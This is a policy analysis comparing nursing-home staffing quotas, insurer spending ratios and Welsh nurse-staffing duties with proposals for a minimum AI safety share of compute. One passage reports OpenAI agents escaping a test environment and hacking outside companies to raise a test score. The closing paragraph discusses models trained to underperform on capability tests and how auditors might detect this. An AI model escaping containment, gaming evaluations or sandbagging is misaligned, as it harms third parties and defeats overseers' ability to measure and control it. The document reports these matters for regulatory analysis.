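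Labour advocates blame the staffing shortage on poor pay and conditions. EPI, a think tank with ties to trade unions, calls it "a pay shortage" and argues that better wages and conditions would bring workers back, including in rural areas. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a medication aide in Rhode Island who left a nursing home job paying $18.50 an hour to work at an assisted living facility, which paid $4 an hour more and had residents with fewer needs. Penn LDI reports that nursing assistants have a median income of $30,586 a year and that their turnover approaches 100 percent annually. The number of certified nursing assistants fell by 20 percent between 2014 and 2024.

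Consumer Voice (2026), which represents residents, replied that the long deadlines and exemptions had already allowed for hiring difficulties. Critics of the industry also doubt that homes are as poor as they say, because some owners take profits through payments to related companies.

Higher pay could bring back aides who left for easier jobs, since they already have the skills. Adding registered nurses in a remote county would take longer, because people have to train first. Exempting areas short of workers is a reasonable response, but it removes part of the protection from residents who may already have the fewest staff.

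The best evidence on closures is a March 2026 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues, which covered almost 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Penn LDI reports that state mandates raised staffing without causing closures. The extra labour cost the average home about $273,000 a year, while its net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000. As in the earlier studies, most of the added staff were practical nurses and aides.

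This is evidence against the industry's predictions, but it does not show that homes could have afforded to meet the federal rule, whose minimums for registered nurses and aides were higher than those in nearly every state. Werner also could not explain the rise in revenue. She suggests that states may have increased their Medicaid rates, in which case the mandates came with extra funding, or that homes may have admitted more short-stay Medicare patients, who bring in higher payments. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit operators, points out in its response, *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing, Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures*, that the study did not examine whether homes cut housekeeping, activities or beds for Medicaid residents. Earlier, Park had found that higher minimums reduced profit margins at nonprofit homes with low staffing, the same group that added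 the most nursing time.

Suppose a home has 100 residents, provides 300 nursing hours a day and cannot recruit anyone. It can meet a daily minimum of 3.48 hours per resident by caring for only 86 people. The 14 who leave, or never get a place, may be worse off than they would have been in an understaffed home. If a home hires staff away from another home, the shortage moves there. Higher wages across the industry would help only if they drew in new workers or persuaded existing ones to stay.

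Many homes do not comply. Florida's minimum rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 in 2001, by Park's calculation, and the share of medium-sized homes that met it fell from 96 percent to 13 percent. In Arkansas, only 4 percent met a new minimum of 3.9 hours. Some inspections that year may have preceded the increases, and Park had no data on exemptions. Still, inspectors cannot realistically close nearly every home in a state, and when most firms break a rule, regulators have little choice but to delay or weaken it.

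Large AI developers have far more money than nursing homes, but a staffing quota could still shift a shortage of safety researchers from one developer to another. If each developer filled its quota by hiring safety researchers from the others, salaries would rise, but the total amount of safety research would not.

Governments can also pay for staffing directly. When California raised its nursing home minimum in 2000, it increased Medicaid payments by about $2.96 per resident day to cover the cost, according to Park. But this funding has little effect where the minimum isn't binding. Ohio set aside $13 million in 2002 to help homes comply with its new standard, but spent only $1 million because 19 homes applied.

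Illinois instead rewards staffing, paying homes a bonus of up to $38.68 a day for each Medicaid resident, depending on how well they are staffed for their residents' needs, according to HealthDay's *Policy Incentivizing High Staffing of Nursing Homes May Improve Patient Health* (2026). In *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026), Andrew Olenski and colleagues found that the policy was associated with modest improvements in some aspects of residents' health. Such bonuses depend on state budgets, and the law that suspended the federal minimum also cut hundreds of billions of dollars from Medicaid. Werner expected the full effect of those cuts to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and warned that they would make it harder for homes to pay their workers.

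## Minimum spending shares for health insurers and New York nursing homes

Two American rules resemble a required share of an AI budget more closely than nurse ratios do. The 2010 Affordable Care Act requires health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care, and New York requires nursing homes to spend at least 70 percent of revenue on care. Insurers did raise the share they spent on care, but mostly by paying more in claims, and premiums hardly fell. New York's rule is harder to judge because, by September 2025, the state had not determined whether homes had complied even in the first year.

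### The medical loss ratio

The medical loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer spends on its customers' care:

medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

The ratio must reach 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for insurance sold to large employers (Cicala, Lieber and Marone 2019, *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*). An insurer calculates the ratio across all its business in each of these markets in a given state. If the ratio is too low, the insurer pays customers a rebate to make up the difference.

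Suppose an insurer collects $102 million from individual customers and pays $2 million in taxes and fees. It spends $76 million on claims and $1 million on quality improvement, such as preventing medical errors and repeat hospital stays. Its ratio is 77 ÷ 100, or 77 percent, so it owes customers $3 million. The remaining $20 million goes to administration and profit.

Before the federal rule, 29 states set minimum spending shares for insurers, but the median was 65 percent and regulators checked insurers' forecasts rather than their actual spending. In states that required at least 75 percent for individual insurance, more than 40 percent of customers in 2010 had plans that missed the minimum. The federal rule uses actual spending, and it was binding for many insurers. The share of people with individual insurance whose plans spent less than 80 percent fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent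 in 2013.

Insurers paid more than $1 billion in rebates for 2011 and less in each of the next two years, but rebates have continued since. Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026) puts them at $1.64 billion for 2024, shared among 8.6 million customers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Insurers set to pay out $759M in 2026 MLR rebates* (2026), insurers expect to pay $759 million in 2026, which would bring the total since 2012 to $15.1 billion.

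Federal officials have cited the rebates and the higher ratios as evidence of success. To estimate what customers saved, they calculated what premiums would have been for current claims at insurers' old, lower ratios. That method assumes the rule had no effect on claims.

### Higher claims, not lower premiums

Cicala and colleagues tested the assumption with insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They used difference-in-differences to compare insurers whose ratio had averaged below the minimum in the five years before the rule with insurers that already met it. They stopped at 2013 because other parts of the reform transformed the market in 2014. Their sample included 184 insurers from the individual market, where those below the minimum had been short by about 8 percentage points on average.

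| Change at insurers that began below the minimum, relative to the others | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | +6.6 points | +8.2 points | +9.4 points |
| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% |

A single estimate for all three years puts the rise in claims at about 7 percent. None of the premium changes in the table is distinguishable from zero. When the researchers accounted for how far each insurer had been from the minimum, they found a statistically significant fall in premiums in 2011, but it faded. If the estimates are taken at face value, higher claims explain a little over half of the rise in the ratio in 2011 and more than nine tenths of it in 2013. One plausible explanation is that insurers cut prices first because they could do that immediately, then raised them again as claims rose.

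In the group market, which was closer to compliance, claims rose by about 2 percent, an estimate too imprecise to rely on.

The timing supports the view that the rule caused the change, since claims at the affected insurers had been drifting down relative to the others and then jumped in 2011. The researchers treated nonprofit insurers as unaffected by the rule, but their results barely changed when they left nonprofits out. Cicala and colleagues think it unlikely that the affected insurers gained sicker customers because of other reforms that began at about the same time, including one that let people stay on their parents' insurance until 26. Even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, the newcomers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing customers to explain the rise, and people under 26 are usually cheap to insure.

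The remaining possible explanations are that insurers offered more generous coverage or tried less hard to hold down what doctors and hospitals charged. Administrative spending at the affected insurers fell by about 13 percent, which is consistent with the second explanation, though the researchers had only one earlier year of data on that spending. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the rise in claims had probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. If so, customers gained something from the rule, though not the lower premiums it was meant to produce.

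### Why a share rule rewards a larger total

The rule limits an insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums, not in dollars. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $80 in claims keeps $20 for administration and profit. Suppose spending another $1 on bargaining with hospitals would cut its claims to $75. Without the rule, it would gain $4. Under the rule, it must rebate the $5 it saved, so it ends up $1 worse off and has no reason to bargain.

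An insurer can even profit from higher costs. If claims rise to $88 and customers will accept a premium of $110, the insurer still meets the minimum and now keeps $22. Electricity companies and other utilities had a similar reason to let costs grow when regulators let them charge a markup over their costs. Premiums did not rise in Cicala and colleagues' data, so the weaker incentive to hold down costs probably mattered more than the chance to keep a larger margin.

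An AI developer's income does not depend on its safety costs in the same way, so it would have less reason to inflate them beyond the minimum. But it would have no reason to economise below the minimum. Under a 20 percent rule, every $1 of safety spending permits $4 of other spending. A developer that wanted to double its capability research could double its safety budget, and an overpriced or pointless safety project would count toward the minimum as much as a useful one.

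### What insurers could relabel

Relabelling seems to explain little of the seven-point rise in the affected insurers' ratios. Insurers had an obvious opportunity to relabel administration as quality improvement, since only quality improvement counts towards the ratio. A nurse who phones patients after they leave hospital, for example, might plausibly belong to either category. But quality improvement was only about 1 percent of premiums. Cicala and colleagues estimate that the affected insurers increased it by 12 percent, which would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the ratio. That estimate is imprecise too, but a much larger increase would have attracted the regulator's attention.

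They also compared insurers' raw claims with the final figures after all permitted adjustments. The adjustments added only 2 percentage points more for insurers that would owe a rebate than for the rest. If the entire drop in administrative budgets had been reported as claims, the ratio would have risen by less than 2 points.

Insurers have limited scope to relabel spending, probably in large part because a medical claim is usually a bill from a separate business for treating a named patient. Most of a nursing home's care spending and most of an AI developer's safety spending have no such outside record. Both consist largely of payroll and supplies, which the firm's own accountants sort into categories.

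### New York's 70 and 40 percent rules

New York passed its spending law in April 2021, after thousands of nursing home residents died in the pandemic. LTCCC's *NY Direct Care Min. Spending Ratio* (2022), a brief from a group that campaigns for residents, describes the aim as keeping money that is mostly public from going to profits, administration and companies the operators own. Massachusetts and New Jersey had passed similar laws in 2020.

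New York's law, *Residential health care facilities; minimum direct resident care spending* (New York State Senate, 2024), requires nursing homes to put 70 percent or more of their revenue into direct care. Spending on resident-facing staff, which counts towards that total, must come to at least 40 percent of revenue. A home's revenue also may not exceed its expenses by more than 5 percent.

| | Included | Left out |
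|---|---|---|
| Direct care (at least 70% of revenue) | Nursing, therapy, food, laundry, housekeeping, building maintenance, activities | Administration, rent, debt payments, depreciation, most taxes |
| Resident-facing staff (at least 40%) | Staff in nursing, therapy and similar services | Kitchen, laundry and housekeeping staff; 15% of the cost of agency nurses and aides |
| Revenue | Payments from residents, insurers and government for care and running the home | Medicaid money for buildings, federal pandemic grants, refunds of a state levy |

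A home with $10 million in revenue must therefore spend at least $7 million on direct care, including at least $4 million on resident-facing staff. The staffing requirement stops the home from reaching 70 percent mainly by spending on building maintenance, food and laundry.

A spending share also corrects a fault of rules that count hours, which treat an aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's. If the nurse earns almost twice as much, her hour counts almost twice as much toward the 40 percent. But the home can also reach 40 percent by paying more for the same staff. Higher wages might persuade aides to stay, but higher fees to a staffing agency might achieve nothing. The 15 percent deduction makes agency staff a less attractive way to comply.

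To discourage agency staffing, the state has narrowed the denominator since the law passed for homes that use little of it. From 2023, these homes could have their spending measured against Medicaid revenue alone. *The Great Reimbursement Race* (Martello and Lee 2025), a presentation by two accountants to nursing home administrators, gives the example of a 120-bed home. Its main requirement, the 70 percent threshold, drops from $8.4 million to $4.7 million, which is only 39 percent of the revenue that would otherwise count.

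### Meeting the share on paper

Martello and Lee also list "reporting strategies" for a home that misses a threshold. In one example, a 200-bed home is $863,308 short of its direct care minimum. They suggest that it check whether it has charged expenses to the wrong department, such as office supplies that administration paid for but the admissions office used. Their calculation counts admissions as care, although it does not appear in the law's list of direct care. The home can also charge software, phones, cable television and staff parties to the departments that use them.

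For the staffing requirement, they suggest that a home run a two-week time study of any registered nurse who has a management post but also does some bedside nursing, then assign part of her salary to resident-facing care. A home can also lower the amount it must spend by reporting less revenue, for example by setting aside money for Medicaid payments it may have to return.

The 200-bed home could eliminate its shortfall without changing residents' care, either by moving a fifth of its $4.3 million in administrative costs to other departments or by reporting about $1.2 million less revenue.

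This doesn't prove that homes have cheated. Martello and Lee tell their audience to document every change and keep it consistent across reports, and some changes would correct real mistakes, since a nurse manager who spends her mornings with residents does provide care. But a home has a reason to look only for errors whose correction would help it. An AI developer under a spending rule would have the same incentive, with vaguer categories and no official accounting manual. It could run a time study in the two weeks before a model's release, when its engineers do the most testing, and apply the result to the whole year.

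A developer could also shrink the budget used to calculate its required safety spending. If the law required a third of the research budget to go to safety, the share Bengio and Hinton's group proposed for voluntary adoption, a developer could record some model training as a product cost and have to spend less on safety.

### Lawsuits and slow enforcement

The governor suspended the New York law until April 2022, and the regulations took effect that December, according to LeadingAge New York's *Nursing Home Minimum Staffing and Spending Regulations Adopted* (2022). By then nursing homes had sued. The Center for Medicare Advocacy reports that a state court dismissed one case in December 2023, and two weeks later a federal court dismissed another, brought by 250 homes and three trade associations.

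In June 2024 the Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court, a state appeals court, ruled against another 130 homes in *Grand South Point, LLC v Bassett* (2024). The homes had argued, among other things, that the law singled out nursing homes unfairly and imposed excessive fines. The judges held that the state had a rational basis for the law, because minimum spending and a profit cap could plausibly improve care. They also held that choosing the percentages was the legislature's job. The federal staffing minimum differed in that an agency had chosen its numbers. The judges called the complaint about fines premature, since the state had not fined any of the homes and none claimed to have been refused a waiver.

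The state has been slow to act on its victory. LeadingAge New York's *DOH Requests Financial Data from Hospital-Based Nursing Homes* (2025) reported in September that the health department had issued no compliance decisions for 2022, the first year of the rule. In March 2025, Martello and Lee complained that the department had not confirmed how it would calculate compliance or when it would audit homes.

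The sanction is also mild. A home that falls short must pay the state the difference, so at worst it spends about what compliance would have cost, only later. If there is any chance that the state won't notice, the home saves money on average by falling short. The payments go into a pool that rewards homes for quality, and Martello and Lee point out that a home could receive money from the pool even if it had missed the minimum. Insurers' rebates also have the weakness of only making up the shortfall, but at least customers get the money.

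It is unclear how many New York homes the rule forces to change. LeadingAge New York, which represents nonprofit and public homes, expected the vast majority of its members to pass easily (*Nursing Home Reimbursement Update*, 2024). It advised them to check that they had assigned costs to the right departments. For-profit homes may be further from the minimum, and their accounts are the hardest to interpret.

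### Payments to related companies

About half of American nursing homes report a loss in any given year, according to Lehigh University, yet investors keep buying them. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024) offers an explanation. An owner can set up a second company that owns the building or manages the home, and have the home overpay it. The home's accounts show high costs and little profit, while the owner collects the profit through the other company. The practice is not illegal, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Nursing Home Industry Profits Obscured by Related-Party Transactions*.

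Illinois requires homes to report these dealings, which gave Gandhi and Olenski two decades of detailed accounts. They compared homes that began buying from a related company with homes that did not, to see how stated costs changed. McKnight's reports that about three quarters of the homes used related companies, and that their costs rose by 20 percent for real estate and 25 percent for management. The researchers used such markups to estimate that 63 percent of nursing home profits in 2019 were hidden in this way, and raised the figure to 68 percent in a 2025 revision. The estimate applies an average markup to every related-company payment, so it is a poor guide to any one home. Some of the extra cost could also have paid for better buildings or management.

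New York's law deals with part of this problem. Rent and administration do not count as direct care, so an owner who charges the home too much rent makes the 70 percent minimum harder to reach. The law also excludes payments to related companies above fair market value when it calculates a home's expenses, so owners cannot use them to avoid the profit cap. But its definition of direct care does not repeat that exclusion. Suppose a home with $10 million in revenue spends $6.5 million on care, and a therapy company with the same owner raises its bill by $500,000. The home can now report spending 70 percent on care, even though the extra money went to its owner's other company. To challenge this, an auditor would have to show what the therapy was worth.

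Insurers that own medical practices can do the same. An insurer with $100 in premiums whose customers need $75 of care owes a $5 rebate. If its own clinics provide the care and charge $80, it owes no rebate and keeps the $5 as clinic profit, which it could not do if an independent doctor billed for the care. Cicala and colleagues' test for relabelling would not detect this, because the payment is a medical claim from the start.

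A developer could likewise buy safety testing from a sister company at twice the market price. If the rule counted chip-hours instead of dollars, overpaying would not help the developer meet the minimum. If the rule counted spending, the regulator could treat all companies under common control as one firm, ignore payments between them, and count only what the group spent on wages, chips and outside services.

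## Duties to provide adequate resources without a fixed number

A law can require an organisation to provide enough resources and to justify the amount, without fixing a number. American hospitals that take part in Medicare must have adequate numbers of nurses, but *Nurse staffing legislation* (Bartmess, 2021) points out that "adequate" is vague unless state law defines it. Wales has made the duty more precise by requiring hospitals to calculate how many nurses are enough. A European code asks AI developers for resources that match their risks.

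### Nurse staffing in Wales

The National Assembly for Wales' *Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016* requires each health board, the public body that runs an area's hospitals, to appoint someone to calculate how many nurses a ward needs for care that "meets all reasonable requirements". It sets no nurse-to-patient ratio. The board must take "all reasonable steps" to maintain the calculated level, tell patients what it is and report to the government every three years. These duties took effect on adult medical and surgical wards in April 2018 and on children's wards in October 2021. In other settings, boards need only "have regard to" the importance of having enough nurses. The act has no penalty clause.

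A board's director of nursing usually makes the calculation twice a year. It combines a planning tool that estimates staffing from how sick the patients are, the judgement of senior nurses, and the ward's record on falls, pressure ulcers, medication errors and complaints. The board adds 26.9 percent to cover absences such as sickness, leave and study, so it must fund about 25 posts for a ward that needs the equivalent of 20 full-time nurses at work.

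The calculation turns a vague duty into a number that outsiders can check. Welsh Government's *Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016* (2025), a summary of the boards' reports for 2021 to 2024, compares the posts that each board calculated it needed with the posts it funded. Most boards funded all or nearly all of the posts they had calculated. The main exception was Betsi Cadwaladr, which in May 2023 calculated that its adult wards needed 730 support workers but funded only 541. By November it had cut the gap from 189 posts to 18.

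In evidence to the Welsh Parliament Health and Social Care Committee's review, *Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act 2016* (2024), Wales's chief nursing officer described how the government deals with such gaps. She had written to one health board that was breaking the law, and the government monitored it more closely until it complied. The board was probably Betsi Cadwaladr, since no other board reported as large a gap.

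The weakness is that the board that pays for the nurses also calculates how many it needs. Cardiff and Vale calculated that it needed 1,014 registered nurse posts for 42 adult wards in May 2021, and 832 for 38 wards in November 2023. Posts per ward fell from about 24 to 22, and the board reported full funding both times. Its wards or patients may have changed, or it may have lowered its standards to save money. Someone who checked only whether funding matched the calculation couldn't tell which.

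| Funded posts on adult medical and surgical wards in Wales | Before the act | November 2018 | November 2021 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 4,154 | 4,396 | 4,271 | 4,035 |
| Support workers | 2,502 | 2,811 | 3,469 | 3,643 |
| Registered nurses' share | 62% | 61% | 55% | 52% |

The number of registered nurse posts rose by about 6 percent when the duty began, then fell below its original level. Support worker posts grew by 46 percent over the whole period. The Welsh Government warns against reading this as simple substitution, saying that nurses have become more willing to delegate, partly because a 2015 framework defined support workers' roles more clearly and partly because staff shortages in the pandemic forced them to. The University of Southampton told the committee that support staff had also grown faster than registered nurses in England, which has no such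 law, so the act may not have caused the shift, though it did not prevent it. The act's definition of nursing care includes work that nurses delegate to others, and a director who believes a ward can manage with fewer nurses and more support workers can write that into the calculation.

Funded posts can also be vacant. The government needs records of individual shifts to find out who was at work, and the boards had no complete set for any year from 2021 to 2024. In Cardiff and Vale's partial records for 2023–24, which cover 14,870 shifts, staffing differed from the plan on 41 percent of shifts, but managers considered it appropriate on about two thirds of those. On another 8.5 percent of shifts, staffing matched the plan but managers considered it inadequate. If the managers were right, a fixed number would have misclassified more than a third of all shifts. But they were assessing their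 own hospitals and had a reason to approve of shortages they could not fix.

Nobody has shown that the act benefited patients. Several witnesses told the Welsh Parliament Health and Social Care Committee that they could not separate its effect from other improvements, such as a new tool for assessing the risk of pressure ulcers. Boards linked only 64 serious incidents and complaints on adult wards to staffing failures in three years, but one board said the threshold for reporting was so high that it excluded most incidents. The Royal College of Nursing in Wales replied that wards covered by the calculation have more nursing staff than they otherwise would, and that research already links staffing to survival. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group to show that the act increased staffing.

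The health minister thought the act's clearest effect was on accountability. Directors of nursing now have a legal basis for asking what staffing is appropriate, whereas discussions used to start from what the board could afford. A head of safety at an AI developer might find a similar power useful, since one member of OpenAI's Superalignment team had apparently done most of the team's arguing over compute. Influence inside an organisation is hard to measure, though. The committee asked the minister to clarify what happens to boards that break the law, and asked for a full academic evaluation once the data were good enough. Cardiff and Vale University Health Board's *Annual Assurance Report on compliance with the Nurse Staffing Levels (Wales) Act* (2026) gives October 2027 as the date for the next three-year report.

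Scotland passed a similar law in 2019. According to *The Scottish Safe Staffing Act at Baseline*, the law sets out guiding principles, duties and a common method for deciding on staffing, but no ratios.

### Staffing committees and public reporting

American states have tried two other ways to raise nurse staffing without fixing a number. Some require each hospital to set up a committee, at least half of it registered nurses, to write a staffing plan based on patients' needs. Others require hospitals to publish their staffing levels, hoping that patients will avoid the worst-staffed ones. *Hospital Nurse Staffing Legislation*, a review of all 50 states, found that eight required committees in January 2024, while seven had a ratio for at least one type of hospital unit.

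*Alternative Approaches to Ensuring Adequate Nurse Staffing* (Han, Pittman and Barnow, 2021) compared these laws with California's ratios. The study applied a difference-in-differences design to national hospital survey data from 2003 to 2018, using about 3,400 hospitals in states without any such law as the comparison group. The sample sizes below come from the publisher's summary of the study, *How do state laws affect hospital nurse staffing?* (Wolters Kluwer, 2021).

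| Type of law | Hospitals | Registered nurses, minutes per patient per day | Practical nurses | Aides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios | 425 in California | +60 | No detectable change | +13 |
| Staffing committees | 1,000 in seven states | No detectable change | −5 | No detectable change |
| Public reporting | 325 in five states | No detectable change | +7 | No detectable change |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a fixed number raises staffing more than a flexible duty does, and it favours the fixed number. The size of the Californian effect is less certain. The data begin in 2003, four years after California passed its law and one year before the ratios took effect, so some hospitals had probably started hiring already, and there was little time to check for earlier trends. The increase of 60 minutes is also about twice what an earlier comparison with other states found. California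 was training many more nurses in those years, and a study with only one state that had ratios cannot fully separate the effect of that training from the effect of the law.

The result for public reporting depends on whether California is included. When Han and colleagues left it out of the analysis, reporting was associated with an increase in registered nurses' hours too, so it may have some effect, though probably a much smaller one than ratios. The result for committees is harder to dismiss because it is based on about 1,000 hospitals. A committee can write a good plan that the hospital does not fund, and Coglianese and Lazer found the same problem in plans to reduce toxic chemicals. The Welsh act goes further by requiring boards to take reasonable steps to maintain the staffing level they calculate.

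This does not show that fixed numbers are the best method for every purpose. In *Understanding Socio-Material Relations*, a study of English and Welsh hospitals, Allen (2025) notes that little evidence yet supports recommending any single way of ensuring safe staffing. Han and colleagues measured nursing hours but left the effect on patients to later research.

### The EU code and American state laws

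The closest AI equivalent is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which a group of experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) call for developers to allocate resources that are "appropriate" to the systemic risks of their models, meaning the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced systems. The measure covers people, money and compute but sets no amount for any of them. Because it includes compute, it addresses the Superalignment team's complaint about a shortage of chips.

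The chapter is meant for few companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the act's systemic-risk obligations. Even those companies can decline the code and use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that declines is still bound by the act but has not accepted the code's measure on resources.

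Under the act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include powers to demand information, gain access to models and recall them. The Commission could demand to know how many people and how much money and compute a developer had assigned to managing these risks. It would then have to decide whether the amounts were appropriate, and the code has no method for calculating them like the Welsh one. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will interpret "appropriate".

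None of the three American state transparency laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, is known to require developers to devote a set amount of staff, money or compute to safety, or even to provide adequate resources for it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the California and New York laws require developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a system card on each frontier model's capabilities and risks. A framework could describe the company's safety team, but publishing it would not ensure that the team is large enough.

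### Proposals to judge whether safety practices are adequate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the state laws leave this gap. Its August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes a federal law under which the government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The law would cover developers that had started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to address five areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and explain why the developer's tests for each were sufficient.

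Government examiners would check whether a developer was following its framework and separately judge whether the framework met the federal standards. Accredited private firms might later take over some of the compliance checks, but ARI would never let them judge whether a framework met the standards, because that judgement shapes what the law will require next. A permanent team would also examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

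ARI's plan sets no minimum safety budget, but part of it resembles a staffing rule without a fixed ratio. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, including the share of AI output that a person had reviewed. The regulator would judge whether human oversight was meaningful by considering whether supervisors had enough information and resources to verify that a system was safe, and whether it produced output too quickly or in too great a volume for them to check properly. If a developer doubled the work that its AI agents did but kept the same reviewers, the reported share would fall or the reviews would become more superficial, and examiners could look for either.

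The standards could rise but never fall below the level of safety already required. That protects the public from backsliding, but it also gives a developer a reason to hide its best methods, because ARI expects regulators to tighten the standards when one company shows that stricter ones are feasible. A developer that is ahead on safety might not mind, because tighter standards would cost its rivals more.

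On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes most of them at length:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
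- Government agencies or licensed testers would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer might have to wait before using it to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate the pace at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

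The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the last principle as a set of capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Of the five principles, this one would most change how a company divides its resources, because a company whose safety research lagged behind its capability research would have to do more safety research or slow its work on capabilities. It would also tie safety requirements to the capabilities that create the danger, which a minimum share of payroll or compute does not. But the regulator would have to judge when a gain in safety matched a gain in capability, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them.

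Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since any such law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic has started to move resources before the law requires it. Parekh reports that it had transferred dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 3 percent of the roughly 3,000 employees it had in May. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 he proposes for the law. He also told readers not to rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

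### Proving a breach

Suppose a developer gives 8 percent of its compute to safety. A regulator with reliable figures can prove a breach of a 20 percent floor by comparing two numbers. To prove a breach of a duty to provide appropriate resources, the regulator must show that 8 percent is too little for the risks of that developer's models. The developer's staff know those models best and can argue that better methods have made a larger share unnecessary.

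Developers will sometimes be right that they need to devote less to safety, and a flexible duty, unlike a share rule, would let them. It can also require more than 20 percent from a company whose models are unusually dangerous. Because it sets no percentage to reach, it gives firms less reason to relabel other work as safety. These advantages matter in an industry whose methods change every few months, but they depend on a regulator that can win disputes with developers over what is adequate.

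One remedy would be for an AI regulator to require each developer to calculate the staff and compute that its safety plan needs, and then to provide them. The breach that the government corrected in Wales was probably a failure of this kind, a gap between what a board had calculated and what it had funded. The AI regulator would have to approve each calculation, as ARI's examiners would approve a framework, to prevent developers from choosing convenient figures.

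The law can also make the developer wait while a dispute is resolved. When a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settle the matter. This would give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. Without such a rule, it could continue for months while the government tried to prove its case. But officials could delay a model for poor reasons, so Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process. ARI would require stronger justification for emergency orders. They would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

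Lawmakers can also combine a flexible duty with a floor. California's hospitals must meet minimum nurse-to-patient ratios and add nurses when patients are sicker. Oregon's ratio law, which took effect in 2024, also gives staffing committees a role. AFT's *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* describes a limit there of five patients for each medical or surgical nurse, falling to four in June 2026, with a two-year exception for rural hospitals whose staffing committees approve it. A similar AI law could set a low minimum share of compute, to catch clear neglect without a long argument, and let examiners decide which developers need to do more.

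## The 2026 proposals for a minimum safety share of AI compute

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers by early August. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the Superalignment team.

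The signers wanted a way to slow AI down if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

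### Two floors and what they leave

The letter did not say how to pace AI. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals. The paper proposes requiring each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. It offers all these figures as examples.

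They would start with a cruder stopgap, in which the government could make developers use all their compute to serve customers, so that they couldn't train new models. The two floors would then let training resume on a small scale.

The 70 percent floor lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. A developer could get around it by having an outside company use its models to generate training data and hand the data back. The proposal would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check compliance.

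The safety floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough that companies could spend it all on capabilities without doing much harm. Regulators would revise the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the floor to about 25 percent. The team wants the government and companies to pilot a floor of 5 to 20 percent immediately. It is confident about imposing strict limits only once AI can fully automate software engineering, which team members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

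Regulators would also measure how capable each company's models were, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors accordingly. They could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The authors think auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

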